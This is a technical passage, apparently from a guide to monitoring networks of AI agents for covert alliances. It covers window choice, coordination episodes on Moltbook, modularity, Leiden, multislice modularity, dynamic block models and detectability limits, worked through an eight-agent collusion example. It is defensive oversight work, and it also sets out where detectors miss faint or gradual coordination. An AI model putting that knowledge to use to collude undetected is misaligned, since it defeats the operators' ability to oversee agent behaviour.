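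Overlap between windows strongly affects how much the network appears to change, but does not shift the peak much. For ordinary cross-team pairs, a tie is missing from one 14-day window and present in the next about 25 per cent of the time if the windows are separate, and 2.4 per cent of the time if each window starts one day after the last. Turnover figures are comparable only if they use the same window length and step.

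### Windows of minutes

Agents may also act together for only a few minutes. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides a 30-day record of Moltbook, from 28 January to 26 February 2026, with 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It defines a coordination episode as at least *k* different agents commenting on or upvoting the same post or comment within a set number of minutes. It merges overlapping windows on the same target into one episode.

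The default setting of five agents and ten minutes yielded 5,479 episodes on posts. These lasted four minutes and involved 8.8 agents on average, and 98.33 per cent ended within a day, so a daily snapshot would hide their timing.

They also matched each coordinated post with others from the same forum and a similar time. They compared how much engagement each received in its first five days, and how often it appeared in periodic copies of the site's feeds. The results for six settings were:

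| Agents (*k*) | Minutes | Post episodes | Extra early engagement | Extra appearances in feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7,485 | 487% | 185% |
| 3 | 10 | 5,010 | 436% | 166% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,040 | 413% | 126% |
| 5 | 10 | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
| 7 | 5 | 3,211 | 402% | 112% |
| 7 | 10 | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |

The number of episodes sometimes rises as *k* increases, although a stricter rule should find fewer. With ten-minute windows, it rises from 5,010 to 5,479 when *k* goes from three agents to five. With five-minute windows, it rises from 3,040 to 3,211 when *k* goes from five to seven.

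Merging could explain why a higher *k* gives more episodes. Suppose six agents comment on a post at once, single agents follow every four minutes, and six more comment together half an hour later. With *k* = 3 agents and a ten-minute window, the single comments are frequent enough to join everything into one episode. With *k* = 5 they are not, and the same comments make two episodes. Merging can also explain why a longer window sometimes gives fewer episodes.

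The two counts for *k* = 5 may also have been mislabelled, since swapping them would make the counts fall steadily with *k* at both window lengths. But Mukherjee and colleagues also give 5,479 for the default setting elsewhere in the paper. Either way, the number of episodes is a poor measure of how much coordination took place. The number of agents involved or the total time would be less sensitive to merging.

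A post counts as coordinated if it attracts several agents quickly, so some of the extra engagement follows from the definition. Mukherjee and colleagues report an association and do not claim that coordination caused the extra engagement. When they excluded accounts linked to the platform's maintenance and testing, the number of coordinated posts in the comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375, and the extra engagement fell from 506 to 365 per cent.

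The dataset's creators describe its labels as weak. They labelled a target suspicious if Moltbook flagged it as spam and it drew a burst of activity, and they also labelled agents that repeatedly joined such bursts. No human reviewer checked the labels, and an unlabelled agent may still be harmful. A detector that reproduces these labels has learned to predict spam flags and bursts of activity, which may have little to do with alliances.

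### Using many windows at once

Four-minute bursts and month-long alliances can occur in the same log. Romero, De Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Multiresolution Analysis and Statistical Thresholding on Dynamic Networks*, avoid choosing one window by testing for changes at many lengths. Their method, ANIE, has three stages:

1. Compare halves. ANIE splits the record into two halves and takes the difference in the number of interactions between them, for every pair of agents. It then does the same within each half, each quarter and so on. These scaled differences are Haar wavelet coefficients.
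2. Combine pairs. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a large table, summarises each agent's behaviour by a few factors. ANIE adds up the differences for each pair of factors, weighting the agents by how strongly they express them.
3. Remove noise. ANIE divides each combined difference by its estimated standard deviation and tests whether it could be zero. Because there are many tests, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings, usually to 5 per cent. It sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the rates from what remains.

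The rebuilt rates have short steps where there is evidence of a quick change and long flat stretches elsewhere.

For the 16 allied pairs, the first 45 days contain 36 expected ties and the last 45 contain 156. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the difference is 8.7 standard deviations. Splitting days 1 to 45 in half gives 18 expected ties in each half, so no change appears there. Splitting days 46 to 90 gives 48 and 108, a difference of 4.8 standard deviations. Halving the window further locates the change more precisely but with weaker evidence.

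However, ANIE is not given the 16 pairs in advance. If its factors matched the three teams, it would test all 400 pairs between A and B together. The expected counts would be 900 and 1,020, a difference of 2.7 standard deviations, which more often than not would not be significant after correction for several hundred tests. To find the alliance reliably, ANIE would need another factor that separated the eight agents from the rest of their teams.

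Romero and colleagues tested ANIE on simulated networks of 50 to 2,500 nodes, including one in which two communities merged for a quarter of the record. ANIE located the abrupt changes while keeping its estimates flat during quiet stretches. To catch the same changes, fixed-resolution methods needed windows so short that they also reproduced noise. The researchers tuned every method to minimize error against the simulation's ground truth, which an operator would not have.

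Another test of ANIE used 59,835 messages among 1,899 users of an online community over 196 days. The coarse scales showed changes near the end of the spring term and the start of the autumn term, and the autumn change was not visible in the number of messages. Both dates were already known, so the test shows that ANIE can recover large events but does not measure how often it reports false changes. In e-mails from the energy company Enron, ANIE found changes concentrated in 2001, before the company's bankruptcy. Much of the later variation between individual pairs disappeared once ANIE combined them.

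ANIE works on a completed record. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of agents and exponentially with the number of levels. The tests also depend on variance estimates that become unreliable at the finest scales, where each interval contains few interactions.

### A procedure for choosing *w*

An operator who needs one window can choose it as follows:

1. Set the longest acceptable lag. The window should be no longer than this, or than the shortest alliance worth finding.
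2. Find the rhythms. Plot activity by hour and by weekday, and check the agents' schedules. Use snapshots that cover whole days and windows that cover whole weeks if the work follows those cycles.
3. Calculate the noise. Estimate *q* from a quiet period and choose the smallest rise *r* that matters. For that rise to equal three standard deviations in the mean of *n* pairs, *w* must be at least 9*q*(1 − *q*)/(*nr*²). Lengthen the window if successive days are correlated.
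4. Pool pairs if the noise requires a longer window than the lag allows. Known teams or a fitted model can supply the groups.
5. Simulate a record in which nothing changes and run the same windows over it. This shows how large a drift chance alone produces, which the operator needs to know before setting an alarm threshold.
6. Repeat the analysis with half and double the window. If a finding appears at only one length, check whether a rhythm, a merged burst or a single unusual day explains it.

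In the running example, detecting a rise of 0.25 in one pair requires 6.8 days of data, so a seven-day window is just long enough and also covers a full week. Detecting a rise of 0.10 would require 43 days for one pair but only three for the mean of 16 pairs. Even with the mean, seven days would be the better choice if the interactions had a weekly rhythm.

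## Finding groups at each moment and linking them through time

The most direct way to follow groups through time is to find them separately in each snapshot, then work out which ones continue groups from the previous snapshot.

### Scoring a division into groups

An algorithm needs a score to choose between two ways of dividing the agents. The usual score is modularity, the share of ties that fall inside groups minus the share expected there by chance. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write it as

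*Q* = Σ [*e*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²].

The sum runs over the groups. Here *m* is the number of ties in the network, *e* is the number inside the group, and *d* is the sum of the members' tie counts, so a tie between two members counts twice. The term (*d*/2*m*)² is the share of ties expected inside the group under the random-rewiring null model.

On an average day before the alliance, the running example has 231 ties. Each team has 57 internal ties and a total tie count of 20 × 7.7 = 154, so

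*Q* = 3 × [57/231 − (154/462)²] = 0.407.

The table compares this division with two others. The last column shows day 30, assuming projection has turned the shared configuration file into 28 ties among the eight future allies.

| Division | Days 1–60 | Days 61–90 | Day 30, with shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.407 | 0.394 | 0.370 |
| The eight, the rest of A, the rest of B, and C | 0.306 | 0.318 | 0.362 |
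| A and B together, and C | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.265 |

The real alliance barely changes the scores, and the three teams remain far ahead. The shared file almost eliminates their lead, even though it involves no alliance.

Many programs multiply the chance term by a resolution parameter *γ*, which is 1 in the formula above. A higher *γ* favours smaller groups, but no value makes the eight a group at average tie rates. Separating them from their teams raises the score only if *γ* exceeds about 2.1. But above about 1.9, the chance term for two allied agents is larger than their tie probability of 0.30, so the score is higher with the eight apart from each other.

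Modularity can also hide small groups in large networks. Merging two groups raises the score whenever they have more than *d*₁*d*₂/2*m* ties between them, and in a large network that number can be less than one. Good and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of 24 groups of five, each fully connected inside and joined to the next by a single tie. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises *Q* from 0.8674 to 0.8712. In a large deployment, one stray message could therefore make two small alliances appear as one. Teams A and B stay separate because they have 20 ties between them, and merging them would raise the score only if they had more than 51.

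### Louvain and Leiden

No known method finds the best division of a large network in reasonable time, so analysts use approximate ones. The most popular is the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, describe 15 years after they helped to invent it:

1. Put every agent in a group of its own.
2. Take the agents one at a time, usually in random order. Move each to whichever neighbouring group raises *Q* most, or leave it where it is if no move helps. Repeat until a full round produces no move.
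3. Turn each group into a single node. The ties between two groups become one weighted tie, and the ties inside a group become a loop.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller network until *Q* stops rising.

Step 3 is irreversible, so it can produce groups whose parts are not connected. Suppose one agent is the only link between two halves of a group, and step 2 moves it elsewhere. Each remaining agent may still be best placed where it is, so the halves stay in the same group with no link between them, and step 3 then merges them permanently. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25 per cent of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16 per cent were disconnected.

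The Leiden algorithm of Traag and colleagues adds a step before the fusion. Within each group, it starts again from single agents and merges them into well-connected subgroups. It then fuses each subgroup instead of the whole group, so later rounds can still separate the subgroups. Traag and colleagues proved that every resulting group is connected. An operator should prefer Leiden for this reason, since a group made of two sets of agents that never deal with each other is poor evidence of an alliance. However, Leiden optimizes the same score as Louvain, so it would not find the eight either.

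### Matching one day's groups to the next

Group labels are arbitrary, so the algorithm may call team A "group 1" on Monday and "group 3" on Tuesday. Analysts usually match groups by their Jaccard overlap, the number of agents in both groups divided by the number in either:

*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|.

Cazabet, Boudebza and Rossetti (2020), in *Evaluating Community Detection Algorithms for Progressively Evolving Graphs*, match two groups if each is the other's closest counterpart and their overlap is above 0.3. This rule gives each group at most one successor. To record mergers and splits, an analyst can instead link every pair above the threshold. Cazabet and Rossetti (2019), in *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks*, call the result an event graph, and its links define the events:

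- Birth: a group has no link from the day before.
- Death: a group has no link to the day after.
- Merger: a group has links from two or more earlier groups.
- Split: a group has links to two or more later groups.
- Continuation: one group links to one other. A change in size makes it growth or contraction.

Suppose a method did separate the eight allied agents on day 61. Team A had 20 members on day 60, and 16 of them remain together, so the overlap is 16/20 = 0.80. Team A and the new group share four agents out of 24, so their overlap is 4/24 = 0.17. The figures for team B are the same. The analyst would record a birth and two contractions with a threshold of 0.3, but two splits and a merger with a threshold of 0.15. Both accounts are defensible, so a report of "a merger" or "a birth" should also state the threshold.

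The threshold also limits how small a breakaway group can be and still be linked to its original group. When *s* members of a group of *n* leave to form their own group, the overlap is *s*/*n*. If five members leave a team of 20, the overlap is 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.3 the new group would look like a birth unconnected to the team.

*Analysis of Social Group Dynamics* (2017) describes a different procedure, used by Palla and colleagues. They combined two successive snapshots into one network and found groups in it. Within each of these groups, they matched groups from the earlier snapshot with groups from the later one, starting with the pairs that overlapped most.

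### Changes that come from the algorithm

The main weakness of matching is that the detected groups may change even when the agents' behaviour has not. Many different divisions can have nearly the same modularity, so a tiny difference in the data, or in the random order of step 2, can change which one the algorithm returns.

Good and colleagues calculated how many divisions score nearly as high as the best one. If a network has *k* similar groups with few ties between them, merging two of them lowers *Q* by at most 2/*k*², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Merging groups in different combinations gives at least 2^(*k*−1) divisions, or more than 500,000 for 20 groups. The best division can therefore be harder to find when a network's groups are clearer and more numerous.

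Rossetti and Cazabet report an experiment that removed a single author from a network of 9,377 co-authors. The Louvain algorithm then assigned about 2,000 of the others to a different group, Walktrap about 500, and Fast Greedy about 3,000. If the authors had been agents, an analyst comparing the Louvain results before and after would have seen about a fifth of them appear to switch alliances because one had left.

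The teams in the running example are more stable, since merging A and B would lower modularity by 0.136. The placement of individual agents is less stable. On an average quiet day, about one of the 60 agents has, by chance, more ties with another team than with its own, and maximizing modularity will tend to place it in that other team.

A more serious error could occur on day 30. The shared file leaves the three teams ahead by only 0.007, and ordinary variation in the other ties would reverse the order about one time in three. Matching would then record the birth of an eight-member group on day 30 and its death on day 31. It would record no event for the real alliance a month later.

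### Making the groups steadier

One remedy is to run the algorithm many times and combine the results. *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2012) records how often each pair of nodes lands in the same group, then clusters those frequencies repeatedly until all runs agree. It reports considerable gains in stability and accuracy. Combining runs on one snapshot removes the randomness of the algorithm but not of that day's ties. An agent that happens to have more ties with another team that day will be misplaced in nearly every run. *Community detection in networks* (2016), a user guide, therefore describes a consensus across several consecutive snapshots, which has the same lag as a time window.

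The algorithm can also start from yesterday's groups instead of from single agents. This is fast and keeps the groups steady, but it makes splits hard to find. When a group splits in two, each agent's closest partners are still in the old group, and the algorithm cannot create a new group by moving agents one at a time into existing ones.

Another option is to carry over part of each tie's past weight. In *Benchmarking Evolutionary Community Detection Algorithms in Dynamic Networks*, Paoletti, Gioacchini and colleagues (2023) tested an exponential average of each tie's weight, with 80 per cent on the previous day's value. A tie that stops keeps 41 per cent of its weight after four days, so old groups fade gradually. New ties receive their full weight immediately.

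Finally, an analyst can penalise change directly. Rossetti and Cazabet give the general form as

cost = *α* × (misfit to today's network) + (1 − *α*) × (difference from yesterday's groups).

With *α* = 1 the past has no influence, and with *α* = 0 the groups never change. The penalty applies equally to false and real changes, so *α* has to reflect how often the operator expects real ones.

### Multislice modularity

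Mucha, Richardson and colleagues (2009), in *Community Structure in Time-Dependent, Multiscale, and Multiplex Networks*, avoid matching altogether by finding the groups of all snapshots at once. They stack the snapshots, which they call slices, and link each agent to itself in the next slice. An agent in a 90-day record thus becomes 90 nodes joined in a chain. The score is

*Q* = (1/2*μ*) Σ [(*A*ᵢⱼₛ − *γ*ₛ*k*ᵢₛ*k*ⱼₛ/2*m*ₛ)*δ*ₛᵣ + *δ*ᵢⱼ*C*ⱼₛᵣ] *δ*(*g*ᵢₛ, *g*ⱼᵣ),

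with the sum over all agents *i* and *j* and all slices *s* and *r*. Its parts are:

- *A*ᵢⱼₛ is the tie between agents *i* and *j* in slice *s*. Agent *i* has *k*ᵢₛ ties in that slice, and the slice has *m*ₛ ties in all.
- *γ*ₛ is the resolution parameter, which can differ between slices.
- *C*ⱼₛᵣ is the coupling between agent *j* in slice *s* and the same agent in slice *r*. It equals a chosen number *ω* for neighbouring slices and 0 otherwise.
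- *δ*ₛᵣ is 1 if *s* and *r* are the same slice, and *δ*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* and *j* are the same agent. Otherwise they are 0.
- *g*ᵢₛ is the group of agent *i* in slice *s*, and the last *δ* is 1 if the two groups are the same.
- 2*μ* is the total of all tie weights and couplings, each counted from both ends.

The first term in the square brackets is ordinary modularity within each slice. The second raises the score when an agent stays in the same group from one slice to the next.

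When *ω* = 0, there is no such reward, and the method finds the best groups for each slice independently. When *ω* is very large, every agent stays in one group for the whole record. The method then compares the total ties across all slices with the sum of the chance terms calculated separately for each slice.

Intermediate values involve a trade-off, which the running example makes concrete. An agent that changes group for one day breaks two couplings, one with the day before and one with the day after. The change raises the score only if the agent's surplus of ties with the other team exceeds 2*ω* plus a small correction of about 0.13 for the chance term. Suppose instead that an agent really transfers from team A to team B on day 61 and adopts B's tie rates. It then has a surplus of about five ties a day with B, and breaks only one coupling. If it visits B temporarily, it breaks two. The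 approximate results are:

| Coupling *ω* | False one-day moves in 60 quiet days | Day on which a real transfer first shows | Longest temporary visit hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 1st | None |
| 0.5 | 13 | 1st | None |
| 1 | 3 | 1st | None |
| 10 | 0 | 3rd | 4 days |
| 50 | 0 | 11th | 20 days |

The third column assumes that an operator reruns the method each day on the record so far. With a coupling above about 147, the method would miss the transfer even in the completed record and would place the agent in A for all 90 days.

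A coupling of 1 works well here because the agents have many ties. In a network with a tenth as many ties, the same coupling would delay the transfer about as much as a coupling of 10 does in the table. No single value works well for every network, so an operator should calculate or simulate the effect for their own.

Mucha and colleagues tried several values of *ω* on a network of 1,640 students, with four kinds of relation as the slices. They found 1,036 communities without coupling, 122 at *ω* = 0.1, 31 at 0.5 and 16 at 1, where every student belonged to the same community in all four slices. They also analysed voting in the US Senate from 1789 to 2008, with one slice for each two-year Congress and *ω* = 0.5. The method found nine communities, two of which correspond closely to the modern Democratic and Republican parties. Only a few Congresses contained three communities at once, which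 they connect with events such as the start of the Civil War. They made these connections after seeing the results, so the example shows that the method gives plausible groups but doesn't measure how often the method is wrong.

Coupling does not help detect the alliance in the running example, because the eight agents never leave their teams. An operator would again need a null model that includes the teams. On a single day, the eight agents have 4.0 more ties than that model predicts. This is weak evidence, since about a million of the 70 million possible groups of this kind have at least as large a surplus by chance. Over the 30 days of the alliance, the surplus grows to about 12 standard deviations.

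### Three classes of method

Rossetti and Cazabet sort methods by which part of the record determines the groups at a given time:

| Class | Groups at time *t* depend on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-optimal | Snapshot *t* alone | Unstable groups look like real changes |
| Temporal trade-off | Snapshot *t* and the past | Errors can build up from one step to the next |
| Cross-time | The whole record, including later snapshots | Each new snapshot requires a fresh calculation |

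Detecting groups separately at each moment and then matching them is an instant-optimal method. Trade-off methods include starting from the previous moment's groups, letting past interactions count towards current ties, and penalising changes in the groups. Multislice modularity is a cross-time method. Rossetti and Cazabet recommend trade-off methods for continuous monitoring and cross-time methods when long-term coherence matters most. Rerunning a cross-time method each day with new data can also change the groups it gave for earlier days, so it is wise to keep the results that were available when a decision was made.

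### When a group replaces its members

Matching rules also determine whether a group with new members counts as the same group, often without the analyst noticing. Suppose an alliance of eight agents replaces one member a day. Successive days share seven agents out of nine, an overlap of 0.78, so daily matching finds one continuous alliance even after all eight founders have left. With weekly snapshots, the group shares only one agent out of 15 with its earlier self. That overlap of 0.07 is far below the 0.3 threshold, so the analyst would record the death of one group and the birth of another.

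If the eight founders later regroup, either they or the group that gradually replaced them could count as the original alliance. Cazabet and Rossetti point out that matching only successive snapshots favours the group that changed gradually, while matching across distant snapshots favours the reunited founders.

The better choice for an operator depends on the risk. If a faulty agent may have contaminated its partners, the operator needs to trace the group's founders wherever they go. If newcomers adopt the group's agreement on prices, it matters more to follow the continuous chain of daily links. The operator can do both by storing the daily links and each group's overlap with its first recorded membership.

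### How the methods compare

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial networks, where they know the true groups. In *A model for generating temporal networks with dynamic community structure*, Zhong, Mondragón and Clegg (2026) generated networks of 500 nodes over ten steps, ten for each setting. They varied how fast the groups changed, how clearly they were separated, and how many nodes joined and left. They compared GenLouvain, a program for multislice modularity, with NFC, which uses random walks, and CLAN, which spreads labels between neighbours. GenLouvain and NFC recovered the groups very accurately when the groups changed slowly, while CLAN did worse in almost every setting. Turnover of nodes lowered accuracy, especially for NFC. This is a particular concern for AI agents, because operators can copy, restart and rename them.

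A method can identify communities' members accurately and still report events, such as mergers, that did not happen. *DynBenchmark* (Brisson, Bothorel and Duminy, 2025) tested Louvain, Infomap and Walktrap, each combined with matching across snapshots, on 9,600 generated histories of ten communities over ten snapshots. Agreement with the true communities was scored by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groups. When the tie probability was 0.5 inside communities and at most 0.05 between them, Louvain scored above 0.8. When only a quarter of each community's members stayed from one snapshot to the next, Louvain and Walktrap still scored about 0.9 at tracking nodes' movements, and Infomap about 0.6. Yet Louvain reported too many new communities early in the histories and too many partial mergers throughout. A few misplaced nodes may be enough to create a false event while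 hardly changing the membership score.

Paoletti and colleagues measured the cost of steadier groups. They made one sudden change at the tenth of 20 snapshots, in 100 networks for each type of change, and ran each algorithm ten times. They counted a change as found once the groups were closer to the new truth than to the old one. The results for splits and births, with median delays in snapshots, were:

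| Method | Splits found | Delay | Births found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain on each snapshot | 88% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Ties with memory | 90% | 1 | 90% | 4.6 |
| Starting from the last groups | 4% | Maximum | 98% | 0 |
| NeGMA | 94% | 0 | 88% | 0 |

NeGMA, the researchers' own method, starts from the previous groups but breaks up any group whose contribution to modularity has fallen. The 98 per cent for births is misleading because the test for counting a birth as "found" is lenient. After a birth, the groups that grew out of the previous partition scored only 0.60 for agreement with the true groups, compared with 0.97 for NeGMA.

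In another test, a fifth of the nodes vanished at each snapshot and returned at the next, while the true groups stayed the same. Memory improved accuracy by 5 per cent and stability by 11 per cent. Starting from the previous snapshot's groups improved stability by 7 per cent but reduced accuracy by 7 per cent, because groups that had merged by mistake stayed merged. Stable output is therefore weak evidence that the groups are correct.

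Whether smoothing helps depends on how distinct the groups are. Cazabet and colleagues compared six methods on 20 random histories for each setting, averaging 100 nodes and 1,200 steps. Plain Louvain with matching agreed best with the true histories when the groups were sharply separated. When the groups were blurred, smoothing the network with the previous groups did better, as did matching across distant snapshots in some cases. Smoothing also merged some distinct groups. Multislice modularity with *ω* = 0.5 gave accurate groups at each step but was among the least steady methods, which suggests this coupling was too weak for those networks.

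## Fitting a model in which agents change groups

Multislice modularity requires the analyst to choose a coupling by hand. A dynamic block model instead uses the probability that an agent stays in its group from one day to the next, which the analyst estimates from the record. The model also assigns a probability to every possible record, so the analyst can compare two explanations of the same record by how likely each makes it.

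### The parts of the model

Matias and Miele (2015), in *Statistical clustering of temporal networks through a dynamic stochastic block model*, combine three parts:

- Hidden labels: each agent belongs to one of *k* groups on each day. The log does not contain these labels, so the analyst has to infer them.
- A transition matrix: the entry *π*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that an agent in group *a* today is in group *b* tomorrow. Each agent keeps or changes its label independently of the others.
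- Tie probabilities: two agents in groups *a* and *b* have a tie on a given day with probability *p*(*a*, *b*). Once the labels are known, every pair is independent of every other pair.

In the running example, suppose that agents could transfer between teams, and that an agent had a 1 per cent chance of doing so each day. The transition matrix would be:

| Team today | A tomorrow | B tomorrow | C tomorrow |
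|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.990 |

### The likelihood

Write *z*(*i*, *t*) for the label of agent *i* on day *t*, and *α*(*a*) for the probability that an agent starts in group *a*. The log-likelihood of a record together with a full set of labels is

Σ log *α*(*z*(*i*, 1)) + Σ log *π*(*z*(*i*, *t* − 1), *z*(*i*, *t*)) + Σ log *f*(*i*, *j*, *t*).

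The first sum runs over agents, the second over agents and days from day 2, and the third over pairs and days. The term *f*(*i*, *j*, *t*) is *p*(*z*(*i*, *t*), *z*(*j*, *t*)) if the pair has a tie that day, and 1 minus that probability if it does not. The second sum penalises moves, and the third rewards labels that fit the ties.

The labels are unknown, so the likelihood of the ties alone is a sum over every possible set of labels. With three groups, 60 agents and 90 days, there are 3⁵⁴⁰⁰ sets, a number with more than 2,500 digits, so no computer can calculate the sum by adding its terms one by one.

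### Fitting by variational methods

A variational method replaces the exact probabilities of the labels with a simpler approximation. Matias and Miele treat the agents' label histories as independent of each other once the ties are known. This is not quite true, since a tie between two agents makes their labels depend on each other, but it makes the calculation feasible. The procedure then maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

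1. Make a first guess. Cluster the agents by their ties over the whole record, giving each agent one label for all days.
2. Update the labels. For each agent and day, multiply the transition probability into each group by the probability of that day's ties and missing ties if the agent were in that group. Weight each partner by its own current group probabilities.
3. Update the parameters. Set each transition probability to the expected share of agents that made that move. Set each tie probability to the expected number of ties between the two groups, divided by the expected number of pairs.
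4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bound stops rising.

As an example of step 2, suppose that an agent was in team A yesterday and that the other agents' teams are known. Today it has six ties with team B and one with team A. These ties are about 26,000 times as likely if the agent is now in B as if it is still in A. Under the transition matrix, staying in A is 198 times as likely as moving to B. Dividing the first number by the second gives odds of about 133 to 1 that the agent has moved, or a probability of about 99 per cent. If it had only one more tie with B than with A, the probability would be about 3 per cent.

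With data only up to the current day, a surplus of three ties with another team makes a move more likely than not. Chance would produce such a surplus, and therefore a false move, two or three times in the 60 quiet days. Including data from later days removes nearly all of these errors. A one-day visit then counts as two moves, out and back, as it does with multislice coupling, so it requires a surplus of six ties.

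The procedure can stop at a poor solution, so the first guess matters. Matias and Miele ran an earlier algorithm from its default random start, and its agreement with the true groups was generally below 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It did much better in some settings when they gave it their own first guess. Their guess assumes that no agent changes groups, so it is less accurate when agents move often or the record is long. In some of their simulations, accuracy fell when they doubled the record from five snapshots to ten.

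### Allowing for busy agents

An ordinary block model expects all members of a group to be equally active. If a few agents on each team send far more messages than the rest, the best fit may put the busy agents in a group of their own. A degree-corrected model gives each agent an activity level *θ* and sets the probability of a tie to

*θ*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ*p*(*a*, *b*).

An agent in team A with *θ* = 2 would have a tie with an ordinary teammate on 60 per cent of days and with an ordinary outsider on 10 per cent. It would have twice as many ties as its teammates, divided among the teams in the same proportions, and would stay in team A. *Hypothesis testing for community structure in temporal networks using e-values* (2025) notes that the model reduces to the ordinary one if all the *θ* are equal. If all the *p*(*a*, *b*) are equal instead, agents differ in activity but there are no communities.

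This lets an analyst separate activity from structure. *KAP-CPD* (2026) uses the model to simulate three kinds of change: half the agents become busier while the others become quieter, a few agents become hubs, or the tie probabilities between groups change. Only the last changes the structure. In the running example, each allied agent's expected ties rise from 7.7 to 8.7 a day, so its *θ* could rise to about 1.13. That would raise the predicted tie probability on the 16 cross-team pairs only from 0.05 to 0.064, far short of the true 0.30, so greater activity cannot explain the alliance.

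The formula is meant for networks with few ties. It would give two teammates with *θ* = 2 a tie probability of 1.2, which is impossible. For a busy log, it is better to model the number of messages, which has no upper limit.

### Choosing the number of groups

More groups always fit at least as well, so the analyst has to charge for them. Matias and Miele use the integrated classification likelihood (ICL). For *n* agents, *T* snapshots and ties that are either present or absent, it is the log-likelihood at the best labels minus

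½*k*(*k* − 1) log[*n*(*T* − 1)] + ½*k* log[*n*(*n* − 1)*T*/2] + ¼*k*(*k* − 1)*T* log[*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

The three terms are penalties for the transition matrix, the tie probabilities within groups, and the tie probabilities between groups. The last is by far the largest because the model allows a new set of between-group probabilities every day. The analyst fits the model for several values of *k* and keeps the value with the highest score.

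The score picked the right number of groups in 88 of 100 simulated records that had four. Matias and Miele suspect that most of the errors came from fits that had stopped too early. They know of no proof that the score finds the right number even with unlimited data. It also failed when they sorted ties into low, medium and high strength.

### Did the agents move, or did the groups change?

If both labels and tie probabilities can change freely, the same record can support two different histories. Matias and Miele illustrate this with 12 nodes at two times. Node 1 is a hub at both times. At the first time, nodes 2 to 6 form a close community, while nodes 7 to 12 are on the periphery with few ties. At the second time, these two sets of nodes have swapped positions.

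Two histories fit the ties equally well. In one, 11 nodes changed groups, with five moving from the community to the periphery and six moving the other way. In the other, no nodes changed groups, but one group became less densely connected and the other more so. The model is not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values give every possible record the same probability, so more data of the same kind cannot show which history is correct.

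Matias and Miele resolve it by requiring each group's internal tie probability *p*(*a*, *a*) to stay constant throughout the record, while probabilities between groups may change. A close community must then remain close, so the first history, in which the 11 nodes moved, is correct by definition.

Under this constraint, a group cannot keep the same members while they interact with each other more or less often. If team A halved its internal messages during a quiet week, the fitted model would either show agents leaving for a looser group or fit that week badly. An operator who sees many agents "move" at once should therefore check whether a team's workload has changed. Matias and Miele also give a weaker constraint, under which a group can be recognised by a stable tie probability with some other group, but the analyst has to know in advance which other group that is.

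Even the stronger constraint fails if all the groups have the same internal tie probability, as the teams in the running example do, because nothing then distinguishes one group from another on the following day. *Nonparametric identification in the dynamic stochastic block model* (Becker and Holzmann, 2018) gives conditions that guarantee a unique answer when ties are either present or absent. For three groups, the conditions require at least 25 agents, three snapshots and six different tie probabilities, with stable internal probabilities for at least two of the groups. The transition matrix must also meet some technical conditions. The running example has enough agents and days, but only two different tie probabilities.

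The practical effect depends on how often agents move. In Matias and Miele's simulations with equally dense groups, the method found the groups at each snapshot almost perfectly, but when agents moved often, it sometimes mismatched groups between snapshots, which made the agents' histories wrong. If few agents move, an analyst can match groups by their shared members. Lin and Lei (2024), in *Dynamic clustering for heterophilic stochastic block models with time-varying node memberships*, proved that this matching is unambiguous if the number of movers between snapshots is less than half the size of the smallest group. With daily snapshots, up to nine agents could move each day if the smallest group has 20 members, but only one if it has four.

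### When groups are too faint to find

Groups may exist and still leave too little trace in the ties for any method to find them. Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, calculated where this happens for *k* equally large groups with one tie probability inside groups and another between them. The groups are detectable if

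*cλ*² > (1 − *η*²)/(1 + *η*²).

The symbols are:

- *c* is the average number of ties per agent in one snapshot. With *n* agents, *c*ᵢₙ = *n* × (the tie probability inside groups) and *c*ₒᵤₜ = *n* × (the tie probability between groups), so *c* = [*c*ᵢₙ + (*k* − 1)*c*ₒᵤₜ]/*k*.
- *λ* = (*c*ᵢₙ − *c*ₒᵤₜ)/(*kc*) measures how much a tie reveals about group membership. It is 0 if ties ignore the groups and 1 if all ties are inside them.
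- *η* is the probability that an agent keeps its label from one snapshot to the next. Otherwise it draws a new label at random from all *k* groups, which may be the same one again.

The formula comes from following information about an agent's label through the network. It travels along ties to other agents and along links that join an agent to itself in neighbouring snapshots. The information weakens by a factor of *λ* at each tie and *η* at each step in time. Above the threshold, the number of paths grows quickly enough to make up for this loss.

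If *η* = 0, an agent's group at one time step gives no information about its group at the next, and *cλ*² must exceed 1 for the groups to be detectable. If *η* = 1, agents never change groups and the right-hand side is 0, so any difference between the two tie probabilities is detectable in a long enough record.

For daily snapshots of the running example, *c*ᵢₙ = 60 × 0.30 = 18 and *c*ₒᵤₜ = 60 × 0.05 = 3. This gives *c* = 8, *λ* = 15/24 = 0.625 and *cλ*² = 3.1. The table shows the same calculation for shorter snapshots, assuming messages arrive at random at a constant rate.

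| Snapshot | Tie probability, same team | Tie probability, across teams | *c* | *λ* | *cλ*² | *η* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.300 | 0.050 | 8.0 | 0.63 | 3.1 | Any |
| 6 hours | 0.085 | 0.013 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 0.95 | Above 0.16 |
| 1 hour | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.17 | Above 0.84 |

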